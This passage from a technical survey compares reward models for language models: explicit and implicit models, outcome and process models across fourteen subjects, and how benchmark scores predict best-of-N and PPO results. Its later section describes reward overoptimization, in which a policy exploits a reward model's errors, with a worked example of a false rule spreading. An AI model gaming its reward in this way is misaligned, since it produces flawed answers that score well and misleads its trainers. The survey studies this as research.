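The main experiments used six instruction-tuned backbones from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and three random seeds for each. In the chat setting, the researchers trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French or Spanish. In a manual check of 40 paraphrases, 39 kept the original meaning.

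The table gives average accuracy in percent for models trained on UltraFeedback. Each test has 200 pairs.

| Test | What changes | Explicit | Implicit | Explicit lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Nothing (ID) | 75.2 | 64.6 | +10.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | Wording | 68.7 | 57.9 | +10.8 |
| UltraFeedback, French | Wording | 64.5 | 61.6 | +2.9 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | Wording | 66.2 | 61.2 | +5.0 |
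| RewardBench mathematics | Subject | 51.3 | 73.7 | −22.4 |
| RewardMATH | Subject | 59.4 | 59.3 | +0.1 |
| RewardBench code | Subject | 75.4 | 83.0 | −7.6 |

The explicit model outperformed the implicit model in all 18 comparisons, one for each combination of backbone and seed, on both the original and the paraphrased answers. Razin and colleagues attribute the in-distribution gap to wording too, since held-out answers resemble the training answers in content but use different words.

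The translations fit this explanation less well. The implicit model trails the explicit one by less on them than on the original English, although they replace nearly every word and so should produce the largest gap. From English to French, the explicit model lost 10.7 points and the implicit model only 3.0. Perhaps these small backbones represent French less well than English, which would hurt the explicit model more. The explicit model is more accurate on reworded answers, but rewording sometimes lowers its accuracy by more than the implicit model's.

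In the mathematics setting, training used 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of right and wrong solutions to competition problems.

| Test | What changes | Explicit | Implicit | Explicit lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardMATH | Nothing (ID) | 97.1 | 97.2 | −0.1 |
| RewardBench mathematics | Wording | 98.8 | 51.5 | +47.3 |
| UltraFeedback, average of four versions | Subject | 48.1 | 46.1 | +2.0 |
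| RewardBench code | Subject | 60.4 | 74.0 | −13.6 |

The 47-point gap is the most striking result, but this test changes more than the wording. *AceMath* (2024) says that RewardMATH and RewardBench both take their problems from MATH500. RewardMATH's right solutions are GPT-4's rewrites of human ones, and *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports that its wrong solutions come from 14 different models. In RewardBench, people wrote the right solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. An implicit model that had learned to reward GPT-4's wording would therefore tend to score RewardBench's wrong solutions too high.

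The explicit model's 98.8% also doesn't show that it can check mathematics. The 1,000 training pairs come from at most 500 problems, so most of the test problems probably appeared in training, and the model may have learned their answers. It could also have relied on the boxed answers in RewardBench's correct solutions. Either way, only what the explicit model learned carried over to human-written solutions.

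### Where the gap shrinks or reverses

The in-distribution gap seems to shrink with more training data. It was 10.6 points with 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. With about 100,000 UltraFeedback examples, Lin and colleagues found gaps of 2.7 points on Gemma 2B, 2.6 on Gemma 7B and −0.1 on Mistral 7B. The recipes and backbones also differ, but a smaller gap makes sense if a larger dataset contains more of the wordings that appear in the test.

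The implicit model often did better on mathematics and code. After chat training, it won 14 of the 18 comparisons on RewardBench mathematics and 13 on code, where the explicit model won none.

Unfamiliar subject matter can't fully explain the mathematics result. RewardBench and RewardMATH draw on the same problems, yet the implicit model leads by 22.4 points on RewardBench and is level on RewardMATH, so the way the answers are written must matter. Human-written solutions are usually shorter than those by language models, so a tendency to favor short solutions would help on RewardBench, where people wrote the correct solutions and language models wrote the incorrect ones. The experiments don't test for this tendency. For code, sensitivity to exact tokens might be an advantage because a correct program and an incorrect one can differ by one small bug. Razin and colleagues leave the reasons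 for these reversals to future work.

The reversal also depends on the training data. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback, the explicit model outscored the implicit one in RewardBench's Reasoning category, 83.0% to 71.7%. When they trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, the implicit model led, 73.6% to 62.0%. The chat-trained models of Razin and colleagues score 63.4% (explicit) and 78.4% (implicit) if mathematics and code are weighted equally, as they are in that category. The explicit model's results are less stable, and it may need more than 2,000 chat pairs to generalize to reasoning.

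### Is the implicit model held back by having to generate?

A rival explanation is that an implicit reward model must learn a harder task. Raising an answer's reward also makes the model more likely to generate that answer, so it might have to learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them, and producing a solution is often much harder than checking one.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use a related idea to explain why training a policy against a separate reward model often works better than direct preference optimization. They prove that under ideal conditions, including perfect optimization, both methods produce equally good policies. They argue that the methods differ in practice because preference data may be enough to learn a simple checker but not a policy that has to produce good answers, even when both start from the same checkpoint.

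Razin and colleagues object that this doesn't explain a difference in ranking accuracy. An implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed during training, not on how high it is. They proved that a model can score every right answer at least δ above every wrong one while making right answers at most e^(δ/β) times as probable as they were before training. With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that limit is about 148. If the original model wrote a correct solution once in a billion attempts, the trained one could rank solutions perfectly and still need millions of attempts to write a correct one.

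The proof shows that such a model exists, not that training will find it. Its bound is also too loose to be useful when β is small. The experiments used β = 0.01, so even a margin of 1 would allow an increase by a factor of e^100. The experimental evidence is therefore more persuasive than the proof.

The experiment used the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is hard to find but easy to check. Each prompt listed the connections in a network of ten points. The chosen answer was a valid route, and the rejected answer was an ordering of the points that did not form a valid route. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B on 1,000 such examples and tested them on 200 more.

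| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Valid routes written | – | 0 |

The implicit model was slightly better than the explicit one at checking routes, but when asked to write one route for each network, it produced no valid routes. So an implicit model can judge solutions without learning to generate them. The result also fits the wording explanation, because every answer is a sequence of the same ten numbers and the test contains no new tokens.

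Swamy and colleagues' argument about policies could still be right. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may help explain why policies trained in the two ways differ. They dispute only that it explains the reward models' accuracy.

### What the match establishes

Because so little else differs, these experiments support the causal claim that changing how the reward is read from the network changes how well the reward model generalizes. Both kinds of model fitted the training pairs with over 99% accuracy, so the implicit model's errors on new wording don't come from a failure to learn the training data. The pattern remained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the researchers varied the learning rate and β.

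They also used this backbone to narrow down which difference between the two kinds of model causes the gap. They built an explicit model that averages the hidden states at every token of the answer instead of reading only the final one, and an implicit model that omits the usual subtraction of the reference model's log probability. The gap remained in both cases, which leaves the implicit model's dependence on specific tokens as the most likely cause.

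*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) compares two finished models from the Tulu 3 series, an explicit reward model and one trained by direct preference optimization. Zhou and Li describe the two as sharing a backbone. The explicit model scored higher both overall (62.7% to 55.4%) and on reasoning items (59.2% to 54.1%). This agrees with the controlled results, although the two models may have had different training data. Zhou and Li also checked the mathematics and code answers for correctness, so the reasoning items test whether a model can pick the answer whose style suits the request, not whether it can find mistakes.

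The explanation also applies to one simple kind of generative reward model. Razin and colleagues trained models to classify an answer as correct or not, and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. After chat training, these models scored 71.4% in-distribution, 66.6% on changed wording and 61.6% on changed subjects. The explicit models scored 75.2%, 66.5% and 62.1%, and the implicit ones 64.6%, 60.2% and 72.0%. Using a word's probability as the reward therefore doesn't in itself cause the implicit model's problem. The yes-or-no models behave much like explicit ones, which also compute the reward from the hidden state after the whole answer.

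These models produced verdicts without written reasoning, so the results don't show how an explicit model compares with a generative one that reasons first. On RewardBench mathematics, the yes-or-no models scored 49.7% after chat training, no better than guessing. Think-RM's gains in mathematics came from written reasoning, which adds computation that neither reward formula describes.

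## Outcome and process reward models across fourteen subjects

Process reward models learn from step labels, which cost more to collect than the final-answer labels used by outcome reward models but show where a solution goes wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found step labels worth the cost because its process reward model picked correct solutions more often than an outcome reward model did, even on 224 questions from science and mathematics exams that were newer than the backbone's pretraining data.

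Most of the evidence for process reward models comes from mathematics and closely related subjects. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, tested whether their advantage extends to subjects such as law, history and medicine. (This is a different team from the one that built LatentRM.)

### Four reward models from each backbone

The researchers trained four kinds of reward model from each backbone:

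- **The outcome classifier** is a scalar model that reads a whole solution and outputs the probability that it is right.
- **The process classifier** is a scalar model that outputs a probability for each step. The lowest one becomes the solution's score.
- **The generative outcome model** writes a check of the solution and ends with "Yes" or "No".
- **The generative process model** writes a verdict on each step, stops at the first step it considers wrong, and then gives a "Yes" or "No" for the whole solution.

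To score a solution with a generative model, Lee and colleagues averaged the probability of "Yes" (relative to "No") over 16 written checks in mathematics and 10 in the other experiments.

For mathematics, the reward models were trained on PRM800K, a collection of solutions with human labels for each step. They were tested on ProcessBench, which has 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions, and on best-of-16 selection for two sets of problems. The backbones had 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

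The wider comparison used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject categories, including mathematics. Each question has up to ten options. For the training data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 84,098 solutions to 5,750 questions. A larger Llama model, given the correct answers, marked the first bad step in each solution. The main backbone was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and two 8-billion-parameter backbones gave the same overall pattern.

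### Familiar subjects, unfamiliar writers

The MMLU-Pro results show how the reward models perform when a different language model writes the solutions. Five models wrote test solutions, and only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had also written the training solutions. The results don't show how the reward models handle a new subject, because all 14 subjects appear in the training data.

Lee and colleagues tested only mathematics and MMLU-Pro in the first version of their paper, from October 2025. The revised version adds GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MedQA (medical exams) and LEXam (law exams). The added questions differ in source and difficulty, but the training subjects already included science, health and law.

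### The order changes outside mathematics

In mathematics, the results agreed with earlier work. The process classifier beat the outcome classifier, and the generative models beat both. With the 1.5-billion-parameter backbone, the outcome classifier did worse than majority voting, which takes the most common final answer.

On MMLU-Pro, the two classifiers scored about the same, and the generative outcome model scored clearly higher. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when each reward model picked one of 16 solutions.

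| Writer of the solutions | Majority vote | Outcome classifier | Process classifier | Generative outcome | Generative process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (also wrote the training data) | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |
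| **Average** | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 |

The generative outcome model leads the outcome classifier by 5.0 points on solutions by the familiar writer and by 2.1 to 4.2 points on the others, so its advantage is not limited to unfamiliar writers. The test has 2,063 questions, which gives a score near 65% a standard error of about one point. The five-point lead is much larger than that, but the differences between the two classifiers are not.

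Lee and colleagues describe the generative process model as "not competitive", which fits the results with few samples. When the reward models choose between two solutions, it averages 57.5% across the five models that wrote the solutions, compared with 58.9% for the outcome classifier and 58.6% for the process classifier. With 16 solutions, it catches up with both, and it beats them on solutions by Gemma and the larger Llama.

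The generative process model also did better than the classifiers on MedQA and LEXam. On these tests, the generative outcome model beat it on solutions by SmolLM3 and was about level with it on solutions by Gemma. The researchers left out solutions by the other models because they were worse than random guessing. On GPQA-Diamond, the generative outcome model did better than the generative process model and both classifiers.

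In an earlier mathematics experiment, *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) trained reward models on solutions by a Mistral model and tested them on solutions by stronger models. The outcome model lost accuracy on the stronger models' solutions. On MMLU-Pro, however, the outcome classifier isn't consistently worse than the process classifier when a different model writes the solutions, so the weakness may depend on the subject or the training recipe.

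The mathematics and MMLU-Pro experiments also differ in backbone, question format and the source of the step labels, as well as in subject. People labelled the steps in PRM800K, while a language model labelled them for MMLU-Pro. Training on PRM800K's solutions with labels from a language model would help show how much of the change in ranking comes from the labels.

### How step errors compound

Lee and colleagues suggest that noisy step labels and errors that build up over long solutions explain why process models are weak outside mathematics.

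Suppose every step of a solution is correct, and a process model wrongly rejects each step with probability e. If the errors are independent and one rejected step is enough to reject the solution, the chance that a correct solution with T steps passes is

$$P(\text{pass})=(1-e)^T$$

When the process model is 98% accurate on correct steps (e = 0.02), a 10-step solution passes 82% of the time and a 50-step solution only 36%.

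Best-of-N selection can hide some of this damage because only one correct solution has to pass. If eight of 16 solutions are correct and each of those eight has a 36% chance of passing, at least one passes about 97% of the time. This could help explain why the generative process model catches up with the classifiers as the number of samples grows.

The paper's own analysis treats the score as a product of step probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the errors on individual steps add up. If f is the true probability that a solution is correct and f̂ is the process classifier's estimate, then

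$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\ln\hat f-\ln f)^2\big]\geq(\sigma^2-2k\rho)\,T$$

Here σ² is a lower limit on the average variance of the step errors, k is the largest number of steps apart that two correlated errors can be, and ρ limits how much nearby errors can cancel out. If the errors are independent, the bound is σ²T, so going from 10 steps to 50 makes the bound on the squared error five times as large and the bound on the error itself about 2.2 times as large. The bound for the generative process model has an extra term for the randomness of its written checks.

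The pass-rate calculation covers only wrongly rejected steps, while this bound also covers wrongly accepted ones. Both assume that errors on steps far apart are largely unrelated. If a process model instead misjudges the whole solution in the same way at every step, solution length has less effect on the calculated pass rate.

The paper proves that an outcome model's error stays below a constant however long the solution is. But the proof assumes that the error's variance doesn't grow with length, which is most of the conclusion. Long solutions could also be harder for a model that gives one overall score. The measurements are better evidence. On MMLU-Pro, both process models lost more accuracy than the outcome models as solutions got longer.

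The results also suggest that how its step scores are combined is not the process classifier's main problem. Averaging the scores, or using only the last one, should reduce the effect of a single wrongly rejected step. But on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, the average gave 63.6% and the last score 64.2%, compared with 64.9% for both the minimum and the product.

Length seems to matter more for the generative process model than for the process classifier. Across the 14 subjects, the correlation between the average number of steps and the improvement over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative model and −0.06 for the classifier. With 14 subjects, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.53 to be statistically significant, so only the first is significant.

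### Wrong steps and right answers

Process models usually treat everything after a mistake as wrong, but a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, as 15.3% of solutions in ProcessBench do. Lee and colleagues call these "aha" solutions, after the moment when a language model notices its own error. They found that process models did particularly badly on them.

Some of these solutions do not involve a recovery. For example, the coat solution that reached 37.50 through a false rule contains no correction. A process model that rejects it is correct, but the rejection is scored as an error.

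This test also favors lenient models. Every "aha" solution has a correct final answer, so a reward model that accepted everything would get a perfect score. In the mathematics experiments, the outcome models' training labels counted a solution as correct only if all its steps were correct. An outcome model that accepts an "aha" solution may therefore have missed an error it was trained to detect.

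To check whether the outcome models were just recognizing the final answers, the researchers replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions. The models' scores fell sharply, so the models use the steps. The test doesn't show whether they can distinguish a solution that corrects an earlier mistake from one that reaches the right answer by luck.

### Noisy step labels

A process classifier needs a correct label for each step, while an outcome classifier on MMLU-Pro needs only the answer key. To test the effect of label errors, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped step labels in PRM800K. They varied the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each step, then measured how well the trained models judged solutions to school mathematics problems. The process classifier's accuracy was very sensitive to this noise, while the generative process model's was less sensitive.

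A low rate of labelling errors can affect many solutions. If each label has a 5% chance of being flipped, a correct 10-step solution has a 40% chance of having at least one step mislabelled as wrong. The process classifier trains only on the steps up to and including the first one labelled as wrong, so a mislabelled step 3 teaches it that a good step is bad and removes steps 4 to 10 from its training.

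The researchers suggest that random noise may have acted as a mild regularizer for the generative process model, discouraging overfitting. A simpler possible explanation is that their data filter, which drops written checks that disagree with the labels, removed many of the flipped examples. This would apply only if they added the noise before filtering.

Random flips also imitate real label errors imperfectly, because a language model is more likely to mislabel difficult steps and may repeat the same kind of mistake throughout a subject.

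Some evidence suggests that the MMLU-Pro labels are unreliable. *ContextPRM* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relabeled the same 84,098 solutions with GPT-4o-mini. The new labels placed the first error earlier in 43% of the solutions, and marked errors in a quarter of those originally labeled error-free. The 43% is not an error rate, because some of the disagreement comes from stricter instructions that also counted irrelevant or illogical steps as bad.

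Better labels, however, seem to help only a little. Lee and colleagues replaced about 60% of the step labels with ones from Gemini 2.0 Flash. In best-of-16 selection, the process classifier improved by 1.0 point and the generative process model by 0.6. Both remained at least three points behind the generative outcome model. Gemini's labels may also contain errors, so accurate human labels could still have a larger effect.

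### How the same solutions became unequal training sets

The generative models learned from checks written by QwQ-32B, the same teacher that Think-RM used. QwQ-32B wrote four checks of every solution for each type of model, and the researchers kept only the checks that agreed with the labels.

For the generative outcome model, a check had to agree only on whether the final answer was right. For the generative process model, it had to match every step label up to the first error. Disagreement on one step was enough to discard a check, so long solutions were less likely to survive. After filtering and balancing the numbers of right and wrong solutions, these training sets remained:

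| | Generative outcome | Generative process |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in mathematics | 34,286 | 35,666 |
| Checks on MMLU-Pro | 171,780 | 94,156 |
| Share of MMLU-Pro checks kept | 51.1% | 28.0% |
| Share kept in engineering | 37.0% | 13.5% |
| Length gap between training and test, all subjects | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Length gap in engineering | 3.6 | 12.7 |

The length gap is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of step counts in training and test solutions. It measures how much, on average, the step counts in one set would have to change to match the other. If training solutions had 4, 5 and 6 steps and test solutions had 7, 8 and 9, the distance would be 3. Before filtering, the gap on MMLU-Pro was only 0.2.

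Filtering therefore left the generative process model's training data less similar to the test data than the generative outcome model's training data was, although both training sets came from the same solutions. In mathematics, the two filtered sets were nearly equal in size, and the generative process model had the smaller length gap.

The difference in size probably explains little of the result. When the researchers trained separate models on single subjects, with far less data for each, the generative models usually lost only a little accuracy and sometimes gained some, while the classifiers lost much more.

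A more direct test relaxed the filter to keep any check whose overall verdict was right, even if it disagreed with the labels on individual steps. This kept 45.5% of the checks, or about 153,000. The generative process model's best-of-16 score rose from 64.3% to 64.8%, closing only about a tenth of the gap to the generative outcome model's 70.0%.

The length gap could explain more, since relaxing the filter reduced it only from 3.1 to 2.0. Subjects with larger gaps showed smaller improvements over majority voting, with a correlation of −0.63. But filtering removes the most checks where solutions are long, so the gap's effect is hard to separate from that of compounding errors. A fairer test would train the generative outcome model on about 94,000 checks with the same mix of subjects and lengths as the generative process model's set. If the outcome model's score stayed near 70%, the filter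 could not be the main cause.

The training format may also have contributed. During training, the generative process model received each solution only up to the first error, but in testing it received the whole solution. The generative outcome model received whole solutions in both training and testing.

Both generative models were also trained on more data than the classifiers, which were not trained on QwQ-32B's reasoning. That reasoning alone can't explain the generative outcome model's lead, because the generative process model learned from the same teacher and only matched the classifiers. The generative outcome model also used more computation, taking about 0.057 seconds per solution, nearly twice as long as the generative process model and more than 100 times as long as either classifier.

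### Process models on the output of reasoning models

Newer language models often reason at length before they answer, with false starts and repeated checks that rarely appear in older training data. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a process reward model trained for mathematics, could guide these newer models. At each step, a language model wrote five possible continuations, and the reward model picked one.

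This improved all four standard mathematics models on all three tests, by 1 to 15 percentage points. The three reasoning models usually got worse. The table shows their accuracy in percent without and with guidance.

| Reasoning model | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
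| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |

Eight of the nine results fell, by 0.7 to 4.6 points. Many of these drops are small enough individually to be chance, but nearly all the results moved in the same direction. The ninth rose by 17.5 points, more than any gain among the standard models. Dontsov and colleagues don't explain this gain, which contradicts their claim that guidance consistently fails for reasoning models.

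To find out why guidance usually failed, researchers tried to predict the process model's rewards from its internal activations with a simple linear formula. For standard solutions, the formula worked well only with activations from the second half of the network. For reasoning-model text, it explained more than 60% of the variation in reward from the second layer on. Early layers mostly capture simple features of text, so the rewards may depend on style.

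They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many features, each active on only some text. They found 50 features that were consistently more active on text written by reasoning models. Forty of these responded to formatting such as spacing, punctuation and special characters, and ten to mathematical content.

This 80% figure is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers chose features that distinguish reasoning-model text from standard solutions, and the two kinds of text look different, so many of those features are likely to be about formatting. To show that formatting drives the rewards, the researchers would need to change the formatting, or switch off those features, and see whether the rewards change. The study also covers only one process model.

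Choosing one step at a time may also be part of the problem. A line such as "Wait, let me check that" makes no visible progress, so a process reward model may score a continuation higher if it proceeds without checking. Ranking complete solutions avoids this.

### From mathematics to code

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* that process models can transfer well to a new subject. They trained one process model on mathematics and another on code, both from Qwen2.5-72B, and used them to select among programs written by three language models on four coding benchmarks. The table shows averages across the four benchmarks.

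| Writer of the programs | One attempt | Majority vote | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The model trained on mathematics did better in eight of the 12 comparisons, worse in two and the same in two. Many of the differences are small. For example, its lead on HumanEval+ was about three problems out of 164 for programs written by the smallest model. The safer conclusion is that training on mathematics worked about as well as training on code.

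The backbone helps to explain this, because a 72-billion-parameter language model already contains a lot of knowledge about code and may need to learn only how to judge a sequence of steps. Label quality could also matter. The mathematics data came from PRM800K and another public collection, and Chen and colleagues kept only steps on which several language models agreed about the error. Language models wrote and labelled the reasoning in the code data.

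The mathematics-trained process model improved on majority voting by 1.1 points on programs written by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, compared with 4.6 points on programs written by the smallest generator model. Process models can therefore be of some use for ranking whole solutions from reasoning models, but the benefit may be smaller.

### Training on more subjects

Transfer from mathematics to law is much weaker. *VersaPRM* (2025) introduced the MMLU-Pro solutions and step labels that Lee and colleagues used, and trained a process classifier on all 14 subjects. Its tests used weighted majority voting, which adds up the reward model's scores for each final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. On law questions, *VersaPRM* reports a gain of 7.9% over ordinary majority voting, compared with 1.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

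VersaPRM's training data included law, so this result shows the value of training on the subject, not the model's ability to handle new subjects. The two models also had different backbones and training recipes.

ContextPRM is a closer comparison because it started from the same checkpoint as VersaPRM and used the same solutions, but it changes both the labels and the input. A standard process model gets all the steps so far, while ContextPRM gets only the question, the previous step and the current one, and evaluates whether the current step follows. On the coat problem, it could flag that taking "the same 10" off a price of 50 doesn't follow from a 25% cut, but it might miss a contradiction with something several steps earlier.

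In nine subjects that are not close to mathematics, ContextPRM improved on majority voting by 6.5 points and VersaPRM by 2.2. In mathematics, ContextPRM scored 2.2% lower than VersaPRM. Changing only the labels or only the input added about half a point outside mathematics, so the improvement depended on changing both. The small effect of new labels alone is consistent with Lee and colleagues' results with Gemini's labels.

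*ContextPRM* also reports that a version of its model trained on a single subject outside mathematics did better than VersaPRM, which had trained on all 14. Judging whether each step follows from the last may therefore carry over to new subjects better than judging whether each step is correct. However, both models had already trained on PRM800K's mathematics solutions.

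## Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning: what benchmark scores predict

Developers want benchmark scores to predict how well a reward model will pick the best of several answers, or how good a policy trained with it will be. Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 for both uses and found that its scores predicted best-of-N results well. In reinforcement learning, however, the three reward models with the highest scores produced three of the six weakest policies.

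### Best-of-16 selection with 113 reward models

For the best-of-N test, Tulu 3 8B SFT (the supervised checkpoint of Tulu 3) generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tasks. GSM8K and MATH cover mathematics, HumanEval+ covers code, and the other four cover general reasoning, factual questions, precise instructions and chat. Each of 113 reward models scored the answers, and the researchers graded only its top-scoring answer to each prompt. The reward models' average results on the seven tasks correlated at 0.87 with their average RewardBench 2 scores.

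The benchmark score therefore accounts for about three quarters of the variation in results (0.87² ≈ 0.76). The 113 models covered a wide range of scores, which raises the correlation, so the benchmark is less reliable for choosing between two models whose scores differ by a point or two.

Scores on the Factuality domain correlated most strongly with the overall results. Math scores predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ especially well. The link to HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, is useful because RewardBench 2 has no coding domain. Focus and Ties scores were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tasks directly requires the skills those domains test.

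Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a weak policy. They also tried the finished Tulu 3 8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but those models gave too many correct answers. If 15 of 16 solutions to a problem are correct, picking one at random succeeds 94% of the time, so a good reward model can hardly do better than a bad one. The 0.87 may therefore not hold for a strong policy on easy tasks.

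### Pairwise accuracy and best-of-four selection

Zhou and Li measured pairwise accuracy and best-of-four selection on RMGAP, which has four answers per prompt. Reasoning was the hardest domain for scalar models. The best of them, Skywork's V2 reward model built on Qwen3-8B, ranked 65.9% of reasoning pairs correctly but picked the right answer from the four only 42.0% of the time. Zhou and Li conclude that high pairwise accuracy doesn't necessarily lead to good best-of-N selection.

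Much of this drop comes from the four-way format, as it does on RewardBench 2, and 42.0% is well above the 29% that three independent comparisons would give. Both measures rank the 11 reward models in the paper's main results in the same order by average score. The order is also nearly the same on reasoning items, where the main exception is a judge that ranks all four answers together and rises from eighth on pairs to sixth on best-of-four. Pairwise accuracy therefore seems adequate for choosing between reward models, but it overstates how often the chosen model will pick the best answer.

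Because RMGAP's reasoning items test style rather than correctness, these results may not apply to selecting correct solutions.

### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Malik and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 of their own scalar reward models. They tested the resulting policies on nine tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and a version of it that Ai2 had trained by direct preference optimization averaged 60.3.

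| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu backbone, training data includes Tulu prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu backbone, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu backbone, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct backbone | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

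In the first group, the reward models' benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but the policies differ by only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5. Two reward models in this group with the same backbone, data and listed settings led to policies 0.8 points apart, so the differences between the group's policies could easily be noise.

The backbone made a difference in a matched comparison by Malik and colleagues, who trained reward models on the same two datasets, with the same learning rate and one pass over the data. The reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT produced a policy that scored 60.4, while two built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced policies that scored 54.5 and 55.8, little better than the starting policy. They describe the Llama models as coming from a different lineage than the policy, although Tulu and Llama Instruct share a pretrained base and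 differ only in post-training. The gap remained when they weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

A mismatch in prompts had a smaller effect. The reward models trained only on Skywork's data had the right backbone, but their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Policies trained with them scored one to four points lower than those in the first group.

Across all 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of about 0.7 with the PPO results. Without the three poor models, the correlation is about −0.7 with the PPO results but about 0.65 with the best-of-16 results. RewardBench 2 can identify very bad reward models, but in this experiment it was misleading for choosing among decent ones for PPO. RM-Bench, PPE and the first RewardBench showed a similar pattern.

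The highest-scoring Llama model was the best of the 17 at picking among Tulu's answers but ranked 15th when used for PPO training. Its poor PPO result therefore can't be explained simply by poor judgment of the starting policy's answers.

### Why a fixed test becomes outdated during training

Best-of-N selection draws every answer from a fixed policy, but reinforcement learning changes the policy, so its answers become less like those in any test made beforehand.

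*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyzes this as a distribution shift. A reward model trained on the starting policy's answers learns the best fit to people's preferences on those answers. Unless the model can represent the preferences perfectly, a different fit will usually be better for a later policy's answers, even with unlimited labels on the starting policy's answers.

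Suppose 1% of a policy's solutions to the coat problem use the false rule that a rise and a cut of 25% always lose 2.50 dollars, and the reward model scores these solutions too high. This error will barely affect the reward model's result on a test that uses the starting policy's answers. But training makes high-scoring answers more common, so the false rule might spread to 40% of solutions. The reward model would then overrate a large share of the policy's answers, while its result on the original test stayed the same.

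Ackermann and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to old preference pairs that have become more typical of the policy. For answers a and b, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(b)}$$

If the probability of one answer has risen from 1% to 40% and that of the other has fallen from 50% to 30%, the pair counts 40 × 0.6 = 24 times as much. Retraining the reward model after every update would take too much compute, so the researchers retrained it in stages. On summarization and chat, this produced better policies than standard training, without new labels. However, the method can't help with kinds of answers that are missing from the old data, and very large weights make training noisy.

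*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found overoptimization, the exploitation of a reward model's errors, in both reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection. It used a larger reward model in place of human judgment. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes how true reward usually changes during reinforcement learning. Let K measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The gain in true reward is at first roughly proportional to √K. Beyond some value of K, which depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from, true reward falls.

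A short run may never reach that point. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge's rewards with an answer key throughout a 100-step training run of Qwen3-1.7B. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign that the policy was exploiting errors. However, 57% of the groups of eight answers were all correct or all incorrect and gave the policy almost no usable signal. A more accurate judge could therefore improve training mainly on the other 43%.

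Another approach is to train the reward model on the policy's own answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* found that, in mathematics and physics, a generative reward model trained this way produced better policies than one trained on other models' answers. It also did better than GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model prompted to act as a judge.

### The same ranking with a different spread

Accuracy doesn't measure the gaps between scores, but reinforcement learning depends on them. Suppose a policy answers the coat problem correctly 20% of the time and outputs 40 dollars the other 80%. Two reward models give these scores.

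| Answer | Share of the policy's answers | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.50 | 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
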